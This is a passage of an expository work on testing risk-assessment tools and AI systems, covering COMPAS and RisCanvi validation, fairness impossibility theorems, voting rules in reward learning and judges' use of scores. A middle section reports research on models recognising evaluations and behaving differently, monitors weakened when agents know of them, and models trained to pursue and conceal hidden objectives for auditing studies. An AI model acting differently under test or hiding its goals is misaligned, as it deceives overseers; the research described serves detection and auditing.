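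RisCanvi has a stricter target than COMPAS. It predicts whether someone will return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. This target depends less on arrests, but officials must apply complicated legal rules to decide who meets it, and they do not update the training data regularly. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies those rules and checked its labels against official ones. They then used it to label 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as the current tool was trained on.

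RisCanvi's predictions were correct for 71.5 percent of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Since 29 percent of them reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 71 percent. The tool achieved its accuracy by rating nearly everyone as unlikely to reoffend, and it missed 84 percent of those who did.

The researchers next looked for better models that staff could still read. Each one adds up whole-number points, and they allowed no negative points, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. They wanted the whole collection of good models instead of a single winner. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but credible accounts of one crime. A model belongs to the set if:

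its error rate ≤ the lowest error rate found + a small tolerance

Singh and Castillo collected 78 models within a tolerance of one percentage point, all with small differences in error rates between groups. The models assigned quite different points to the same facts, yet a prison could have defended choosing any of them.

The researchers measured disagreement by how often two models drawn at random would give the same person the same prediction. The 78 models form 3,003 possible pairs. If one model disagrees with the other 77 about a prisoner, 77 pairs conflict, and if the models split evenly, 1,521 do. In principle, accurate models could conflict a great deal. If each model were wrong about 30 percent of people, and the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible across prisoners, two random models would agree only about 57 percent of the time, according to a bound that Singh and Castillo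 prove.

The real figure was 91 percent. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70 percent of the prisoners, because their errors tended to involve the same people. That is reassuring, but for about three in ten prisoners, most of whom had scores close to the cut-off, the prediction depends on which model the prison chose. Other researchers have found more disagreement among models built on the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suspect they found less because their extra requirements excluded some of the more unusual models.

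An ordinary validation study would not reveal the problem, because all 78 models would perform about equally well. Singh and Castillo propose running all of them and giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of them produces. A prisoner then counts as a likely reoffender only if every model predicts it. They base the rule on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. They also describe it as a built-in appeal, since a prisoner would otherwise have no way of knowing that an equally good model gave a lower score. Catalonia has not adopted the rule.

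| People released in 2019 | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RisCanvi as used now | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| One points model, on average | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The rule wrongly flags far fewer people than a single points model, but misses nearly twice the share of reoffenders. Whether the rule is better depends on how much harm one thinks each kind of mistake does.

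Some of the gain in accuracy probably has little to do with settling disagreements between models. The training data included people released from 2015 to 2018 only if they had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. The models were therefore trained on a group in which reoffending was much more common than among people released in 2019, and any rule that lowers scores would partly correct for this. Raising the cut-off of a single model might improve accuracy about as much. The stronger reason for the proposal is that it can help a prisoner whom one model happened to rate harshly, which raising that model's cut-off would not do.

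### Three assumptions behind the old tests

Validation studies of risk scores worked as well as they did because three assumptions were roughly true: the outcomes eventually became known, the people in the test resembled the people the tool would later score, and the formula worked the same way whether or not it was being tested. All three assumptions are much less safe for language models and agents.

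Researchers can check a recidivism prediction against court records, which are an imperfect record of crime but eventually show whether the defendant has a new charge. There is no such record for a language model's summary of a contract, so someone has to read the contract to check it. If the work is long or specialised, checking it may take as long as doing it, and the person checking may know less than the model. Some work can be checked reliably, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify step by step. For much of the rest, developers rely on human ratings or automatic tests, and models can learn to score well on these without doing the work.

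Waiting for outcomes is also less useful than it was. Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998, and reporters could study it in 2016 because agencies were still using it. Developers now replace language models within months, so a two-year follow-up of an AI agent would usually describe a system that few people still used.

For risk scores, too, testing never perfectly resembled use. The Loomis court worried that nobody had completed a study of COMPAS in Wisconsin, and Lin and colleagues found that whether people or formulas predicted better changed with the base rate. Still, a formula receives the same few facts about everyone, which limits how strange a new case can be. A tester could list every possible combination of the PSA's nine factors and check the score for each, but nobody can list every document a language model might read or every sequence of actions an agent might take.

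The number of uses matters as well. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of tasks and that testers try n tasks chosen at random from real use. The chance of seeing no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on a fraction p of tasks, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a failure rate of 0.3 percent is still quite possible after 1,000 clean tests. COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders in the two decades to 2018, according to Dartmouth College, whereas a popular AI system can handle a million requests in a day. At that failure rate, it would get 3,000 of them wrong. The calculation also assumes that testers can sample from real use, so it can understate the risk from attackers who search for inputs that cause failures.

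Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no finite set of observations can, in general, certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Some inputs always remain untested, and good results on the tested ones do not logically rule out bad behaviour on the rest. The proof covers the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can verify narrow systems under restricted conditions. The proof is a reason to limit what an agent can do, since a tester is more likely to cover a small set of actions than an open-ended one.

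### Models that recognise a test

The third assumption hardly needed stating for COMPAS. People might answer the questionnaire differently if they knew researchers would study it, but the formula would turn the same answers into the same score for a judge, a reporter or a student. A language model's output can depend on anything in its input, including signs that the situation is a test. Test scenarios often contain such signs, such as tidy files, invented company names and a conspicuous opportunity to misbehave close to the task.

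In 2025, researchers measured this ability by giving language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections and asking which came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, and a group of people reached 0.92. AUC means the same here as it does for COMPAS, so the model separated tests from real use considerably better than COMPAS separates people who will reoffend from those who won't. Newer models may well do better.

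Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the model's belief that it is being tested while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic tried this in 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had written in a number of safety tests that it thought it was being tested. The company's researchers suppressed internal features connected with that suspicion, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The model's good results had therefore depended partly on recognising the tests, although suppressing features can also disturb a model in other ways.

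In a 2026 experiment that Großmann describes, Deckenbach and colleagues gave models further training on texts that explained how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, including researchers' descriptions of their own tests, so publishing a thorough account of a safety test may help later models recognise it.

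Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. A model that treats a scenario as fictional may act recklessly because there is no real victim, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. Either way, testers who want to know how the model behaves in real use learn only how it behaves when it treats a situation as a test.

Monitoring a model in real use avoids artificial scenarios, but the model may still know it is being observed. Großmann cites Kale and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors became less reliable when agents knew about the monitoring. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by replaying tasks from real users, but this helps only until a model learns to detect the remaining differences.

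### Looking for a planted objective

If a model can behave well throughout a test for the wrong reason, testers need a way to find that reason. They also need to know whether their methods work, which is hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. In 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed this by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking other people to look for it.

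The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models. One document might describe a preference for recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others it had only read about. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when that made its answers worse for users. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

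Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the data for suspicious documents, used sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features, and tried unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not identify the objective.

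The result supports giving auditors more access than a chat window, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. The training data also contained hundreds or thousands of documents that pointed to the planted objective. If a model learned a bad objective from ordinary rewards, a search of its training data might not find such obvious evidence.

In a larger exercise in 2026, researchers released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. The researchers had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools, and it did best with tools that questioned them in many varied ways. Tools that read internal features helped in some cases but were less effective overall. Persistent questioning can therefore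 reveal a good deal about a model, at least when the planted behaviour appears fairly often in conversation.

### Why people still test behaviour

Outsiders can test a system's outputs without the developer's help, a practical advantage that no other method matches. Rudin and colleagues spent much effort reconstructing one curve in the COMPAS formula and still could not confirm it. ProPublica, by contrast, needed only public records to measure how often the scores were right. Customers can usually test an AI model in the same way, even when its developer won't release the weights.

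Testing a system's outputs is also cheap. Dressel and Farid's study, which put a widely used commercial product in doubt, paid its 400 participants at most $2,400 in total. A language model can answer thousands of test questions for a few dollars. Researchers can repeat the questions on each new version to see whether it has improved, whereas an explanation of one model's internal features may not carry over to the next.

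Testing behaviour also makes it possible to compare systems that work in very different ways. Lin and colleagues could compare a person, a questionnaire and a statistical model by how well each ranked the same probationers. Such a comparison is often more useful to people choosing a system than a partial explanation of how each one works. It can mislead if one system detects that it is being tested and the others do not, so testers now have to check for that.

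Testing a system by its outputs can find real faults, even when it misses others. ProPublica found that 61.2 percent of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of women with the same rating did. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Singh and Castillo compared RisCanvi's predictions with what people did after they left prison, and found that the tool had missed 84 percent of reoffenders. Reading its list of 43 factors would not have revealed this, because the factors seem sensible enough.

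## The dispute over racial error rates and the conflict between fair goals

ProPublica's best-known finding about COMPAS also came from testing its outputs. ProPublica split its two-year file by race and counted how often the scores were wrong for Black and for white defendants. Northpointe used the same counts to argue that the tool was fair. Both sides calculated correctly, and before the end of 2016 researchers had proved that a tool can rarely meet both sides' standards of fairness at once.

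### One set of counts, two conclusions

The file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. "Higher risk" again means a score of 5 or more.

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black, no new arrest or charge | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest or charge | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest or charge | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest or charge | 461 | 505 | 966 |

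ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend, then compared COMPAS's error rates by race. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 805 of 1,795 Black defendants higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23.5 percent. Among those who did reoffend, it had more often labelled white defendants low risk (461 of 966, a false negative rate of 47.7 percent) than Black defendants (532 of 1,901, or 28.0 percent).

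Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique that instead compared how often defendants with the same label reoffended. Of the 2,174 Black defendants COMPAS had labelled higher risk, 1,369 reoffended, a positive predictive value of 63 percent. For white defendants, the figure was 505 of 854, or 59 percent. This means 37 percent of the Black defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend, compared with 41 percent of the white defendants, so on this measure COMPAS was slightly harsher on white defendants.

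The two comparisons matter to different people. A judge who sees a higher-risk label needs to know how often such labels turn out to be right. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled higher-risk.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as higher risk. But the gap remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk.

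ProPublica cited likelihood ratios in response to the charge that it had ignored base rates. A likelihood ratio divides the share of reoffenders who have the higher-risk label by the share of non-reoffenders who have it. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, from which ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, 59 percent of white defendants with the higher-risk label reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants. The ratio measures how much the label multiplies a person's odds of reoffending, and white defendants started from lower odds. ProPublica could fairly have complained that the label was less informative about Black defendants than about white ones.

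### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Chouldechova showed that the base rate ties these figures together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

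FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same PPV and FNR in two groups, only the first term can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

In ProPublica's file the base rate is 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37 in both groups, the false positive rates would have to be:

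Black defendants: 1.058 × 0.639 × 0.63 = 0.43

White defendants: 0.650 × 0.639 × 0.63 = 0.26

So a gap of 17 points appears even when the tool performs identically for Black and white defendants on the other two measures. The real gap was 21 points, and the extra four points arose mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones.

A developer could equalise the error rates instead, but then the higher-risk label would mean different things for Black and white defendants. With a false positive rate of 0.32 and a false negative rate of 0.37 in both groups, 68 percent of the Black defendants labelled higher risk would reoffend, compared with 56 percent of the white defendants given that label. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

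Barenstein's correction to the file would change the inputs, but the conflict would remain as long as the two base rates differed. Those rates measure arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime.

Chouldechova then examined how unequal error rates affect defendants when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a policy has only two sentences, one long and one short, the gap in average sentence between two groups of non-reoffenders equals the difference between the sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the higher-risk label added 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts (12 × 0.214). Among reoffenders, the gap would be 2.4 months. If a high score instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, the same errors would give Black defendants more of that help.

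### The theorem and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's identity applies to a tool that sorts people into two categories. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: at every score, the share of people who reoffend matches that score in both groups.
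- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Suppose a group has N people, of whom μ reoffend. Calibration means that the scores in the group add up to μ. Ten people who each score 30 percent contribute 3 to the total, for example, and 3 of them reoffend. Now let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The total is then:

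(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N, so that μ/N becomes the base rate p, and rearranging gives:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. Suppose the scores are calibrated and reoffenders average 0.6 in each group. Non-reoffenders must then average 0.42 in a group with a base rate of 51.4 percent and 0.26 in a group with a base rate of 39.4 percent, which violates the second condition. A calibrated tool can meet both conditions only if the base rates are equal or if it predicts perfectly, giving every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

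The proof does not depend on a computer, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict. However, nobody can measure that conflict unless the judge writes the estimates down.

Since 2016 researchers have looked for ways to weaken the result. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a 2023 study which found that tools can often satisfy several fairness measures at once if small violations are allowed, and that more accurate tools can come closer. But Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Neither is true in the Broward data, where equal error rates would leave the predictive values more than ten points apart, a gap few people would consider small.

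Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their conduct in response to the rule, and proves that a designer can then equalize both error rates and predictive values. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect tool can do this only if people's responses make the groups' base rates equal. People would have to know the rule and consider it before acting, which is more plausible for planned offenses such as tax evasion than for impulsive ones such as street fights.

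Removing information about race from the data does not solve the problem. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), if the base rates differ, removing everything that distinguishes the groups, both overall and separately among reoffenders and non-reoffenders, also removes everything that predicts reoffending.

### The cost of equal error rates

If a county must choose between fairness measures, it helps to know what it would give up under each. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated this for Broward County. They assumed that detaining someone does an amount of harm c, measured in violent crimes prevented. A court that weighs only this harm against public safety should detain everyone whose risk of violent crime is at least c, whatever their race. The researchers proved that the best rule with equal false positive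 rates also uses a cut-off, but generally a different one for each race.

They then built their own model of violent rearrest from the Broward data, leaving out race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. They assumed the county would detain 30 percent of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. With a single cut-off, the county would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those not rearrested for violence, the rates would be 32 percent and 14 percent.

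The table shows the effects of imposing fairness rules while keeping the number of detainees the same. "Low risk" describes people who would have been released under the single cut-off.

| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

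The drawbacks arise because the county has to release some people above the single cut-off and detain people below it instead. To equalise false positive rates, it would mostly release higher-risk Black defendants and detain lower-risk white ones.

A 7 percent increase in violent crime is serious, but part of it comes from holding the number of detainees constant. A county could also narrow the gap by raising the cut-off for Black defendants and keeping the one for white defendants unchanged. That would put fewer people in jail and detain no additional white defendants, but those released would commit more crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also measured crime by arrests and left out long-term effects, such as how time in jail affects someone's later chances of work.

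*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) develops the point about separate cut-offs with an odd example in which officials give cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require Black defendants to reach a higher score than white defendants to get the money. This is a good reason to reject equal false positive rates as a general test of fairness. It is a weaker argument against using them for jail decisions, because people have much more reason to complain about being locked up by mistake than about receiving cash by mistake.

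A risk score can be calibrated and still be used to discriminate, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show. Suppose 20 percent of people in each racial group reoffend and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. A dishonest designer uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20 percent. Every score is correct on average, yet the court detains only Black defendants. COMPAS is close to calibrated by race. Among people who scored 7, for example, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended. Northpointe answered ProPublica's charge with such figures, but they did not rule out discrimination, and outsiders who could not see the formula could not rule it out either.

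Some people would choose the fairness measure to suit the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a medical score read by a doctor who sets a single cut-off. That is sensible, but agencies used COMPAS for bail, probation and parole, so the same score would have to meet different standards in the courtroom and the probation office.

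### Green's objection

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) accepts the impossibility theorem but argues that it has led people to ask too narrow a question. The theorem takes as given that the groups have different base rates and that the state punishes people with high scores. Green thinks reformers should try to change those conditions.

Northpointe had written that the groups "happen to have different distributions of scores". Green answers that past and present discrimination made them different. He asks readers to imagine a risk tool that predicts perfectly. It would satisfy calibration and both balance conditions, because perfect prediction is one of the theorem's exceptions. But using it would leave the inequality in place, because a larger share of Black defendants would still go to jail, partly as a result of conditions that discrimination had created.

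Green proposes reducing the differences between groups before anyone reaches a courtroom and making the consequences of a high score less severe. Under Chouldechova's formula, if the higher-risk label added one month instead of twelve, the average gap between Black and white non-reoffenders would shrink from 2.6 months to about six days, even if the error rates stayed the same.

This does not help a judge who must decide a bail case tomorrow and can only detain or release the defendant. Closing gaps in schooling or employment takes decades, and some rule must govern bail in the meantime. But a legislature can change the penalties much sooner. Corbett-Davies and colleagues are also less opposed to Green than a reader might infer from their calculations, since they say that social services or supervision outside jail might work better than detention.

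### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) extended the argument from risk scores to AI in general. Eckersley, who then worked at the Partnership on AI, lists systems that already make hard moral trade-offs. These include autonomous weapons, tools that ration medical care, and risk assessment, which weighs danger to the public against the harm that prison does to defendants and their families.

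Eckersley cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and his colleagues as signs that fairness has impossibility results, but most of his argument rests on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. An AI system that maximised total happiness would choose an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one. A system that maximised average happiness would sometimes add a few tortured people rather than many fairly happy ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one conclusion that most people find unacceptable.

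Such proofs often construct a cycle. One principle makes outcome A better than B, a second makes B better than C, and a third makes C better than A. A system with a single numerical objective has to rank the outcomes, so it must violate one of the principles. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this, because people's judgments can contain the same cycle.

Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. In one version, the system leaves some comparisons open. It must leave at least two open, because being sure that A beats B and B beats C would commit it to A beating C. In the other version, the system assigns probabilities to the possible orders. Every order violates at least one of the n principles in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more, which is one in three for three principles. When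 no option is clearly ahead, the system can ask a person.

The proposal fits an AI agent better than a risk tool, because an agent can stop and ask before it deletes a file. A risk tool already advises a person, and a court has to detain or release someone even if the tool does not choose. Eckersley's bounds also apply only to conflicts that form a cycle, and the fairness proofs contain no cycle.

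Eckersley ends by conjecturing that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. The first conjecture resembles a common worry in alignment research. The second is harder to accept, because an agent that is unsure of its goal may still want money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal.

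### Training on people who disagree

Language models raise a conflict between people as well as between principles. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that gives each answer y a score r(y), usually by assuming that:

chance that a rater prefers y to z = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

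This treats disagreement among raters as noise around one correct score. If they disagree because they want different things, fitting the scores is in effect a vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula "a hidden ballot box".

The voting rule can decide the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be 23 raters and three answers:

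| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The method discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

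Ordinary reward learning corresponds to the first of these rules. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give any answer any score, the scores follow the Borda order. C therefore gets the highest reward, even though 13 of the 23 raters prefer B to it. Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that people love or hate, and critics say this makes results bland. Many developers first replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority view. The model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and in this example all three tie.

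Adding a near-copy of one answer can also change how Borda count ranks the others. Suppose the language model also produces a reworded copy of C, and raters split evenly between the two versions. If we count wins against every other answer, B now has 37 (11 against A and 13 against each version of C), and each version of C has 36.5. B has overtaken C, although no rater has changed their mind about either. Language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

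The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings avoids all such problems. As Conitzer and colleagues set out his conditions, the rule must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent group ranking, and follow any preference that everyone shares. The group's order of two options must also depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions let one person dictate the group's ranking. In practice, voting systems give up the last condition, which is the one that the copy of C broke.

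Reward models can do worse than voting systems. A real reward model must score every answer with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, because fitting other comparisons reduces the total error more.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the example of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for college. In an invented version, 80 of 100 students find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20 gain 10 units each. Including the information produces a net gain of 120 units, yet the answer without it wins 80 percent of comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons would teach the language model to leave the information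 out. Asking each rater more questions can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can, under some conditions, reveal divisions of opinion that one cannot.

A developer could also use a method called a maximal lottery, which varies the answer instead of picking one winner. In the 23-rater example, it would give answer A 27 percent of the time, B 64 percent and C 9 percent. No other answer or mixture of answers would beat this mixture on average. The Borda winner gets the smallest share. Researchers have used the same idea in a training method called Nash learning from human feedback, in which versions of a model compete to produce the answer that raters prefer.

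Such cycles may be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that they become almost certain as the number of raters grows. This result can't hold for every population, since raters who all agree never produce a cycle, but it suggests that developers can't count on more raters to settle contested questions.

Raters may also have reasons to misreport their views. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove this incentive, such as choosing one rater at random and following that person's preferences. Under that rule, nobody can gain by lying, but a person with very unusual views will occasionally decide for everyone.

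### Base rates and rankings

The fairness theorem and Arrow's theorem both prove that reasonable demands conflict, but they concern different problems. The fairness theorem concerns base rates, and even a single person who wanted all three of its conditions could be unable to have them. Arrow's theorem concerns the rankings of several people, each of which may be consistent, and does not involve base rates.

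The two problems therefore have different remedies. Perfect prediction would end the conflict over COMPAS's error rates, but agreement between ProPublica and Northpointe could not have made the error rates and predictive values equal at once. The voting problem would disappear if the 23 raters came to agree, but perfect knowledge of what they want would not resolve their disagreement. Eckersley presents the two kinds of result together but does not derive either from the other.

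Judges, defendants and victims may rank the fairness measures differently, and Arrow's theorem applies to a legislature that wants to combine their rankings. Unlike a language model, which can give different people different answers, a court has to apply one rule to everybody.

### Pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to deal with disagreement. Asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, an "Overton" model, named after the Overton window of acceptable opinion, would set out all the reasonable positions. A "steerable" model would answer from whatever perspective the user asked for. A "distributional" model would match a population, so if 60 percent of residents favoured a ban, 60 percent of its answers would too.

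*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods for all three. For steerable models, developers can train separate reward models for different users or groups. For distributional models, they can compare a model's answers with opinion surveys. Overton answers used to need several models, including one to merge the others' views, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives.

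Each approach has a drawback. A distributional model can match the overall spread of views in the city and still give every user a one-sided answer. A steerable model may give people answers that match what they already believe. Overton answers seem best for a contested political question, but somebody must decide which positions are reasonable. An agent that has to act also cannot carry out all of them. For example, an agent booking a delivery into the city centre has to send either a van or a bicycle.

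*Position* (2026) argues that pluralism also needs fixed minimum standards that no user or majority can override, and accepts that these would exclude a great many of people's actual preferences. Others would choose principles through a fair procedure. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that people must then agree on what makes a procedure fair.

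## Judges given scores and people supervising AI

People arguing over error rates assumed that a higher-risk label harms a defendant. That depends on the judge, who may follow the label, ignore it, or use it for a purpose its developers never considered. Even an accurate score improves decisions only if the judge reads it, believes it, learns something new from it and acts differently.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, set out the problem in a review of research on courts. A formula predicts from recorded facts, X, such as age and past arrests. A judge knows those facts and also sees things the file leaves out, U, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Fatigue or a defendant's manner can sway the judge too, although they reveal little about risk, and the review treats them as noise, ε:

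formula's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

A score helps if it reduces the effect of the noise without leading the judge to neglect U. Even then the sentence may stay the same, because judges also think about deterrence and blame. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Kentucky and Virginia

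Kentucky made one of the earliest statewide attempts to change bail through risk scores. A 2011 law required judges to consider a score and made release without payment the normal outcome for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the economist Megan Stevenson, found that about 90 percent of defendants would have been released immediately without paying if judges had followed the recommendations, but 29 percent were. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends within the state.

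She and the economist Jennifer Doleac then studied sentencing in Virginia, where the legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people who had been convicted of a drug, theft or fraud felony, faced jail or prison, and had no violent convictions. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, though judges could ignore the recommendation.

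Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off. These defendants differ very little, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off probably comes from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation clearly had some influence on judges, although they followed it for fewer than half of the defendants who received it.

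The next step was to estimate what the tool did overall. Sentences might have changed after 2002 for other reasons, so the economists used defendants who were not eligible for scoring as a comparison:

effect of the tool = change among eligible defendants − change among ineligible defendants

Giving judges the scores had almost no net effect on the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences, because judges became more lenient with people who scored low and harsher with people who scored high, and the two changes cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that new felony convictions fell, although the shift toward incarcerating riskier people could have reduced crime. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

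Judges' treatment of young defendants explains much of this. Youth raises a risk score substantially, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. An economist who looks only at reoffending would count each of these lenient sentences as a mistake, but the judge may have understood the risk and decided that a 19-year-old deserved less punishment.

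Kleinberg and colleagues estimated large gains from replacing bail judges' predictions with an algorithm's. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that if some of those judges were deliberately lenient toward young defendants, part of the estimated gain came from overruling the judges' values. New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk of flight, so Kleinberg and colleagues could reply that the judges should not have been lenient for other reasons. But then the improvement would require judges to accept that rule as well as the algorithm's predictions.

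Virginia also scored people convicted of sex offences, and for them the tool could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. People just above a cut-off got sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it. Even so, average sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise that a low score protected judges from blame for a lenient sentence, as lenient recommendations may have done for the bail judges Albright studied.

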